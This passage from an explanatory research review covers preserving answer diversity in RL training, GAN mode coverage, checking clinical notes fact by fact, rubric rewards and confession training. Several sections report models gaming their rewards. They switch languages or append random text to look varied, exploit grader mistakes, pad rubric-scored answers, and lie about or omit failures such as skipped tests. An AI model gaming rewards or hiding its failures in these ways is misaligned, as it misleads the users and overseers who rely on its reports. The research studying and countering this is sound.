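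*Poly-EPO* (Orney, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to packing by scoring whole sets of answers. A set's score is its average reward multiplied by its diversity, which an AI judge measures by grouping answers that use the same strategy. Each answer's training signal is the average score of the sets that include it, minus the average score of all sets.

For example, suppose a policy gives four answers to a maths problem, and training scores every possible pair. Two answers are correct and use the same method, one is correct and uses another, and one is wrong and uses a third. If diversity is the number of methods in a pair divided by two, the signals are:

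| Answer | Signal from its own reward | Signal from pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Each correct answer with the shared method | +0.25 | 0 |
| Correct answer with another method | +0.25 | +0.17 |
| Wrong answer with a third method | −0.75 | −0.17 |

Set scoring favours correct methods that are less common and is more lenient towards new methods that fail. In Orney and colleagues' experiments, it improved results on repeated attempts at maths problems by up to 20%, and the models' answers stayed more varied.

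### Rewarding at least one success

The usual measure for repeated attempts is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) explains that ordinary training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k for large k. The policy may converge on a wrong approach before it has sampled a rare correct one.

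*Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2025) gives every answer in a group the score of the group's best answer. A failed attempt can therefore be rewarded when another answer in its group succeeds, so training is slower to eliminate approaches that haven't worked yet. In the paper's experiments, pass@k kept improving and pass@1 didn't fall.

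This reward doesn't directly protect different correct methods. For a single problem, pass@k depends only on the success rate p, so a policy with five correct methods scores the same as an equally successful policy with one. The reward does shift emphasis toward hard problems. With k = 8, a small improvement on a problem the policy solves 5% of the time raises the reward about 90 times as much as the same improvement on one it solves half the time.

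That emphasis can hurt easier problems. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, an update that raises pass@k lowers pass@1, because changes that help with hard prompts interfere with easy ones. Training for a very large k also provides little learning signal. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) points out that if a policy solves a problem once in eight attempts, its pass@256 is already almost 1. If the policy never solves the problem in the eight attempts used for training, it has no success to learn from.

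### Making answers in proportion to their reward

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, train a policy to match a whole distribution instead of maximising its average reward. Their target gives each answer a probability proportional to

π_ref(y) exp(15 r(y))

where π_ref is the original model and r is the reward, rescaled within each group of answers. This has the same form as the ideal policy under the usual penalty, with β set to 1/15. Two equally good answers should therefore keep their original proportions, and an answer that was rare at the start remains rare.

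The training loss is new, however. For each sampled answer, it takes the squared difference between the log of the policy's probability and the log of the target probability. If a good answer becomes too common by chance, the loss lowers its probability even though its reward is high. The full method also divides the log-probabilities by the answer's length for stability, so its target is not exactly the one above.

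Zhu and colleagues report that FlowRL's average maths scores were 10.0% above GRPO's and 5.1% above those of PPO, another standard method, and that its solutions were substantially more varied. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) objects that FlowRL still minimises reverse KL, so it remains prone to mode-seeking. Zhu and colleagues chose reverse KL because they can sample from the policy but not from the target. A flexible policy could match the target under either direction of KL, but in practice an answer that the policy never samples provides no training signal to correct its omission. *GFlowRL* (2026) reports that the extra network FlowRL uses to scale its target becomes unstable with very large models, and replaces it with an estimate from each group of answers.

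### When variety is superficial

A policy learns whatever kind of variety its reward measures. Li and colleagues replaced DARLING's classifier with a count of short word sequences that appeared in no other answer. On maths problems, the policy often earned this reward by switching languages or commenting on how hard the problem was. Its average pass@1 was 22.5%, compared with 23.4% for GRPO and 26.9% for DARLING.

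*Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) describes a similar trick. The model answered a maths question correctly, which earned the accuracy reward, and then added random text, which made the response look different. When the researchers gave diversity credit only for text that resembled the question, the model added random text on related subjects. The trick disappeared when a reward model scored the entire response instead of just the final answer.

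*Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) limits the diversity reward and gives it only to correct answers. The limit reduces the incentive to cheat, but a correct answer followed by random text would still earn the reward. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) requires each response to reach a minimum quality score and also penalises excessive length, the wrong language and stray formatting.

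Even a classifier of meaning can reward variety that a user didn't ask for. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a user asked for one place to buy a wallet, without the reasoning. The original model answered "Amazon" all four times. After training with DARLING, it suggested three different shops in four answers, but gave several reasons each time.

The effect of a diversity reward may also be temporary. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) rewarded language models for moving away from what they and other models had already said. Separate conversations then differed more from one another, but the models still didn't keep exploring new ideas over a long conversation.

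### What filtering can't restore

Developers can also select from a policy's outputs without changing the policy. In 2018, Samaneh Azadi and colleagues did this with GANs, using the discriminator to decide which generated images to keep. If an ideal discriminator assigns an image probability D of being real, then D/(1 − D) equals p/g, the ratio of the image's frequency in the real data to its frequency in the generator's output.

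Suppose the real data is half cats and half dogs, but the generator makes 90% cats and 10% dogs. The ratio of real share to generated share is 0.56 for cats and 5 for dogs. Keeping every dog and one cat in nine restores the right balance but discards 80% of the images. If only 0.1% of the generated images are dogs, the filter has to discard 99.8%. If the generator never makes dogs, even a filter with perfectly accurate scores can't restore them.

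Reranking, in which a critic picks the best of several answers, has the same limit. If 1% of a policy's stories are tragedies, only 15% of batches of 16 contain one, and the critic will pick it only if it scores higher than every comedy in the batch. Changing the prompt can do more because it changes what the policy samples, as it did for the models asked to name US states.

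## Does checking against a list of expected content recover omissions?

Checking an output item by item against a list of what it should contain recovers some omissions that an overall verdict misses. In the clinical study, two versions of this check caught 25% and 37% of the notes with a missing fact, with few false alarms. Using a list as a training reward makes answers more complete, but it also encourages padding. The check can't catch an omission if the list leaves out the same item.

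### Starting from the real images

A filter can only choose among images the generator already makes. Several GAN methods avoid this limit by starting from each real image and measuring how well the generator can produce it.

Che, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Mode Regularized Generative Adversarial Networks*, add an encoder, a network that turns an image back into noise:

1. Take a real image x, say a dog.
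2. The encoder E converts it to a noise value, E(x).
3. The generator turns that noise into an image, G(E(x)).
4. An update makes G(E(x)) more like x and raises the discriminator's score for it.

The addition to the generator's loss, averaged over real images, is

λ₁ d(x, G(E(x))) − λ₂ log D(G(E(x)))

where d measures the difference between two images, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of each term. (The paper's main formula has a plus sign before the second term, but the algorithm in its appendix has the right one.) If the generator makes only cats, every real dog now adds to its loss.

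Che and colleagues tested this on images of three digits side by side, which have 1,000 possible combinations, some rarer than others. Across four versions of the dataset, an ordinary GAN missed an average of 89 to 205 combinations, while their GAN missed 32 to 72.

However, a generator that can reconstruct a dog may still never make one in normal use, because the encoder might map dogs to noise values that a random draw almost never produces. *VEEGAN* (Srivastava, Russell and colleagues, 2017) deals with this by comparing noise instead of images. It adds a network, the reconstructor, which learns to map the real images onto the whole bell-shaped distribution from which the noise is drawn. If half the real images are dogs, about half of that distribution then corresponds to dogs. When a generator turns noise from the dog half into a cat, the reconstructor maps the cat to the cat half. The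 recovered noise doesn't match the original, and the loss penalises the difference.

On a grid of 25 clusters, VEEGAN found 24.6 on average and an ordinary GAN found 3.3, though only 40% of VEEGAN's points were close to a cluster. According to the paper, an ordinary GAN can find all 25 with other settings. On Stacked MNIST, VEEGAN found 150 of the 1,000 modes and the ordinary GAN found 99.

Li and Malik (2018), in *Implicit Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, remove the discriminator altogether. Training draws a large set of generated images, finds the one nearest to each real image, and moves it closer. The loss is

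sum over real images i of (min over generated images j of ‖generated image j − real image i‖²)

In the earlier example, two real images are 10 units apart and both generated images are on top of the first. The loss is 0 + 10², or 100. Moving one generated image 1 unit towards the uncovered real image lowers the loss to 81, and the loss keeps falling until the generated image reaches it. Under the original GAN loss, the same first step makes the loss worse.

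Li and Malik prove that, under certain conditions, their method is equivalent to maximum likelihood. Researchers still use it to preserve variety. For example, *WIMLE* (2026) applies it to models that predict the results of an agent's actions.

*A Non-Adversarial Approach to Idempotent Generative Modelling* (2025) notes that the loss measures distance in only one direction, from real images to generated ones. The loss therefore ignores any generated image that isn't the nearest to some real one. A generator could add many poor images without raising its loss, as long as it still made a close match for every real image.

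Covering everything doesn't have to lower quality, though. *Mode Penalty Generative Adversarial Network with adapted Auto-encoder* (Lee and Lee, 2020) keeps a discriminator and adds a penalty for distance from a set of real examples, with more weight on those the generator has recently missed. On the grid, this GAN covered all 25 clusters, and 93% of its points were close to a cluster.

Except for VEEGAN, which compares distributions of noise, these methods check whether the generator covers each real example. An AI judge can do something similar with the facts in a transcript.

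### Checking a clinical note fact by fact

The AI judges that Fox and colleagues tested on clinical notes read the whole note and gave one verdict, and they barely noticed missing facts. The researchers then built a pipeline that never asks whether anything is missing:

1. A model lists the clinically important facts in the transcript, without receiving the note. It finds about 39 per consultation.
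2. A second step removes duplicates and unsupported facts, and grades how serious it would be to lose each of the others. About 38 remain.
3. For each fact, a judge decides whether the note contains it fully, partly or not at all. Another check goes over the facts judged absent.
4. The pipeline flags the note if any fact graded critical is absent.

A simpler version only lists the facts and checks each one. On held-out consultations, its paired discrimination on omissions was 0.786, where guessing would score 0.5. The best of the ordinary judges scored between 0.53 and 0.65 on the same pairs.

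With the rule in step 4, the full pipeline flagged 24.6% of all notes with a planted omission and 2.7% of clean notes. When the missing fact was critical, it flagged 39.7%. Each flag identifies the missing fact, so a doctor can check it straight away.

A second method uses the list-then-check instructions from the early GEPA search in a single call. Given a reasoning budget, this judge flagged 36.9% of notes with omissions and 6.2% of clean ones, counting any score below 10 out of 10 as a flag. It cost about 5 cents a note, compared with 45 cents for the full pipeline, but it outputs only a score, so a doctor would have to search for the omission.

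Fox and colleagues chose both flagging rules after seeing some of the results, which could make the rules look better than they are. The pipeline's rule still worked on the omissions that hadn't influenced it, flagging 27.8% of them.

A more serious concern is that the test may be circular. The researchers built it by listing facts from transcripts, so a judge that works the same way might have an unfair advantage. They reply that a cruder fact-checking method with its own instructions scored 0.801 on the same held-out pairs. A physician on the research team reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and the best ordinary judge disagreed, without knowing which verdict came from which, and agreed with the pipeline on all ten. Neither check is fully independent, but together they make it unlikely that the improvement is only an artefact of the test.

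### Why averaging hides a missing fact

Averaging the 38 verdicts into a coverage score makes a single omission hard to detect, because one missing fact lowers the score by only 1/38, or 2.6 percentage points. Clean notes also score below 100%, because they can leave out minor facts and the judge makes mistakes. In the study, clean notes averaged 95.3% and notes with an omission averaged 92.9%, a gap that ordinary variation between notes easily hides.

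Fox and colleagues compared the two approaches on the same verdicts. At a false alarm rate of 2.1%, a threshold on the average caught 7.6% of the notes with omissions, while the rule about critical facts caught 20.6%.

The rule depends on good severity grades. When it was extended to facts of middling importance, it caught 59.0% of notes with omissions but also flagged 35.7% of clean ones. The cruder method, which checked about 62 facts and flagged a note if any wasn't fully covered, flagged 98.7% of clean notes.

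### Is it the list, the verdicts or the extra reasoning?

The pipeline gives the judge a list, asks for a separate verdict on each fact, and uses more computation. Fox and colleagues tested these differences on the reserved pairs:

| How the judge worked | Paired discrimination on omissions |
|---|---|
| One score for the note, no reasoning | 0.570 |
| One score, with the list of facts | 0.634 |
| One score, with reasoning | 0.670 |
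| One score, with the list and reasoning | 0.699 |
| A verdict on each fact, no reasoning | 0.786 |

The list alone closes about a third of the gap between the first row and the last, and reasoning alone closes nearly half. Even a judge that uses the list and reasoning together falls well short of one that gives separate verdicts. Both scores with the list come from single runs, so the exact shares are uncertain. How much reasoning helps also depends on the instructions. It added only 0.013 with a carefully written prompt that included eight worked examples.

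A judge that gives one score can be given the complete list and still not use it properly. Asking a separate question about each fact, such as the clindamycin allergy, forces the judge to check whether the note mentions it and record the answer.

### What the fact-by-fact check still misses

Both methods fail almost completely when the missing fact appears elsewhere in the note. Of 57 such notes, the pipeline flagged none and the single-call judge flagged four. The remaining mention is usually under a different heading. For example, the examination section might omit a finding that the diagnosis section still relies on.

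These omissions can still matter because a doctor who reads only the examination section won't see the finding. Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section separately but haven't tested this.

The pipeline is also poor at detecting false statements, because adding a falsehood to a note doesn't remove any of the listed facts. On added or altered content, its coverage score had a paired discrimination of 0.661, compared with 0.978 for the single-call judge. The pipeline therefore needs a second judge to check accuracy.

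Both methods raised many more false alarms on real notes from commercial scribes. The pipeline flagged 51.7% of the notes with a verified omission and 22.4% of those in which an earlier audit had found no errors. The single-call judge flagged 85.1% and 44.2%, respectively. Some of these false alarms may be real omissions that the audit missed. With a stricter threshold, the single-call judge caught 32.2% at a false alarm rate of 5.2%, while the best ordinary judge caught 29.9% at 9.8%. This improvement is much smaller than the one on the planted omissions.

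### Rewarding a policy for covering the list

Developers can also use a list as a training reward. They write a rubric for each prompt, a set of criteria such as "mentions that the drug is unsafe in pregnancy", and an AI grader decides which ones an answer meets. The usual reward is

R = (sum of w × s) / (sum of w)

where w is the weight of a criterion and s is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it doesn't. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) found that this kind of training worked significantly better than training on a judge's overall rating.

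The formula is an average, so, like the coverage score, it can give different patterns of verdicts the same reward, as Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*. An answer that leaves out a warning worth three points scores the same as one that leaves out three details worth one point each. Their alternative treats the verdicts like answers in an exam, where some questions reveal more than others about a student's ability. It raised a small model's average score on the criteria by 1.7 points compared with standard training.

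Averaging probably does less harm in training than in checking single notes. A hospital has to decide whether 93% coverage is low for a given note, but training typically compares several answers to the same prompt, so even a small difference in coverage can favour the more complete one. The full pipeline's coverage score reached 0.762 on paired discrimination, which is closer to this kind of comparison.

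Rubric training does make answers more complete. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions and found that the gains were mostly in completeness. But the model also learned to exploit the grader's mistakes. They measured the share of newly credited criteria for which three stronger AI judges all rejected the credit. When GPT-4o-mini graded the medical answers, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training. With GPT-OSS-120B, a much more accurate grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

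Many of the grader's mistakes were missed omissions. In 36% of the cases, a criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them, as when an answer gives a drug's dose but not how often to take it. In another 35%, the grader gave credit for something the answer implied or left unsaid. Splitting the task into small questions doesn't remove this weakness, because a grader can still overlook what is missing from a single item.

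### Padding

A better grader can't fix a reward that counts only what is present. In RubricHub, a popular collection of rubrics, about 90% of the criteria require an answer to include something and only 9% require it to avoid something. A long answer has more chances to include what is required, and few criteria penalize what it adds. Mahmoud and colleagues found that even with the stronger grader, judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while judges without it preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers had become less accurate, concise and relevant.

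Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, treat this as a reward for recall without precision, much like Li and Malik's loss, which ignores surplus images. Their reward, FORK, adds the missing half:

1. Split the answer into units of about one sentence.
2. Give each criterion one credit, shared equally among the sentences that address it. If four sentences make the same point, each gets a quarter.
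3. Count a sentence as necessary if its total credit reaches a threshold, which the grader sets for each answer.
4. Precision, P, is the share of sentences that are both necessary and true. Recall, R, is the usual rubric score.

The reward combines them:

(1 + β²) P R / (β² P + R)

where a larger β gives more weight to recall. Suppose β is 1. An answer that covers 90% of the rubric, but in which only 30% of the sentences count, earns 0.45. A tighter answer with 85% coverage and 60% precision earns 0.70.

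In Ryu and colleagues' experiments, models trained with FORK covered about as much of the rubrics as models trained with the standard reward, and their answers were up to 2.6 times shorter. On medical questions, GPT-5.4 preferred the standard-trained model's answers to the original model's only 10.6% of the time, compared with 68.0% for the FORK-trained model's answers. GPT-5.4 may itself overlook omissions, but the separate rubric scores suggest that the shorter answers didn't lose much of the listed content.

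A simpler way to discourage padding is to add general criteria against excessive and off-topic content. According to Ryu and colleagues, Viswanathan and colleagues did this after finding that a model they had trained on checklists began its answers with wordy preambles.

A precision term makes gaps in the rubric more harmful. Suppose an answer has ten sentences, all necessary and true, and covers the whole rubric, so it earns a reward of 1. If it adds an important warning that the rubric's author forgot, the standard reward stays at 1. Under FORK, precision falls to 10/11 and the reward to 0.95, so the policy scores higher if it leaves the warning out.

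### Confessions

Detecting non-disclosure requires a different kind of list, one that covers what the policy was supposed to do and whether it did it. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Manas Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to write this list itself. After the model gives its main answer, the researchers ask it for a "confession" that lists the instructions it should have followed, reports whether it complied with each, and mentions anything it was unsure about. A judge scores the confession only for honesty, and that score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer.

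Separating the two rewards removes the usual penalty for admitting a problem. If an agent skips a test, admitting this in its confession can't lower the reward for its answer, and the agent can earn a further reward for honesty.

Joglekar and colleagues trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on situations unlike those in its training. When the model lied or left out a failure in its main answer, it often admitted this in its confession, although training made its confessions only modestly more honest.

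The method assumes that telling the truth is the easiest way to earn the confession reward. If the judge can't tell that a confession has left something out, an incomplete confession can earn as much as a full one, and the original problem returns. A judge with the agent's log would be harder to fool. A model can't confess to a mistake it hasn't noticed. The main answer may still omit any mention of the skipped test, so someone has to read the confession or pass it on to the user.

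### Who checks the list?

The main objection to all these methods is that the list can be incomplete too. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen and colleagues examined a deployed system with 43,227 scored items and found about ten times as many omissions as wrong inclusions in the model-written answer keys. That count relies on AI judgments, but it agrees with their controlled experiments.

How serious the problem is depends on where the list comes from. A clinical transcript contains the facts that the note should record, so whoever writes the list only has to find them. Fox and colleagues' extraction model recovered 646 of the 650 facts that people had already listed from a set of consultations, excluding three lists that failed a quality check. Writing a list from memory, such as every word that means "big", is much harder.

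If a rule defines the complete set, a model should write the rule as a program instead of listing the members. Chen and colleagues tested both methods on their word lists with a 3-billion-parameter model. Its F1 score was 0.26 when it listed the matching words and 0.999 when it wrote a program to find them. But no such rule can produce all the synonyms of a word, or everything a patient should know about a drug.

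An answer key can also be checked against answers known to be correct. If it rejects one, the key is faulty. Chen and colleagues tried this on tests that models had written for computer programs. Most of the test suites were far too strict, rejecting 58% to 92% of correct programs, depending on which model wrote them. They then discarded every suite that failed a known-correct program. The remaining suites wrongly rejected at most about 5% of other correct programs, but only 5% to 39% of the suites remained.

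Many of the discarded suites could be repaired. They usually paired a sensible input with the wrong expected result, so the researchers ran the known-correct program on that input and substituted its result. For one 14-billion-parameter model, this raised the share of usable suites from 21% to 69%. The repaired suites still caught about 95% of faulty programs.

The false rejection rates depend on which correct programs the researchers use. The programs in the main test came from models in the same family as a model that wrote some of the suites. On correct programs from other families, the repaired suites wrongly rejected between 7.5% and 16%, depending on their author. The repair also can't add a test that the author didn't think of, and it needs a program that already solves the problem.

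When an answer key is checked against known-correct answers, the chance of finding a gap depends on the gap's size and on which answers are used. If the key lacks half the valid answers, checking three chosen at random will reveal a gap 87.5% of the time, but if the key lacks only 5%, the same check will reveal one 14% of the time. Answers that people think of themselves are likely to reveal fewer gaps, because people tend to think of common answers first, and a key is most likely to include those already.

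A good answer can satisfy every item on an incomplete checklist of required content, so someone also has to check several good answers for anything important that the checklist lacks. Ryu and colleagues describe a method by Rezaei and colleagues that automates something similar. During training, it compares the policy's answers with another model's and then adds criteria. This comparison can't reveal a warning that both models leave out.

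Combining lists from several authors helps if the authors miss different items. If two authors each miss 20% of the items independently, their combined list misses 4%. If they miss the same items, as two copies of one model may, the combined list still misses 20%. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) treats any single rubric as an uncertain estimate of what matters, and describes reward hacking as overfitting to that estimate. On this view, developers should train on several different rubrics, though meeting a criterion that all of them lack would still earn no reward.

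Drawing on another source of information can fill gaps in a list that adding more authors can't. Ryu and colleagues mention DR Tulu, a system that bases its criteria on search results and updates them as new content and new faults appear during training. For a clinical note, a list drawn only from the transcript will miss a dangerous drug interaction the doctor never mentioned, but a pharmacist or a drug database could add it.
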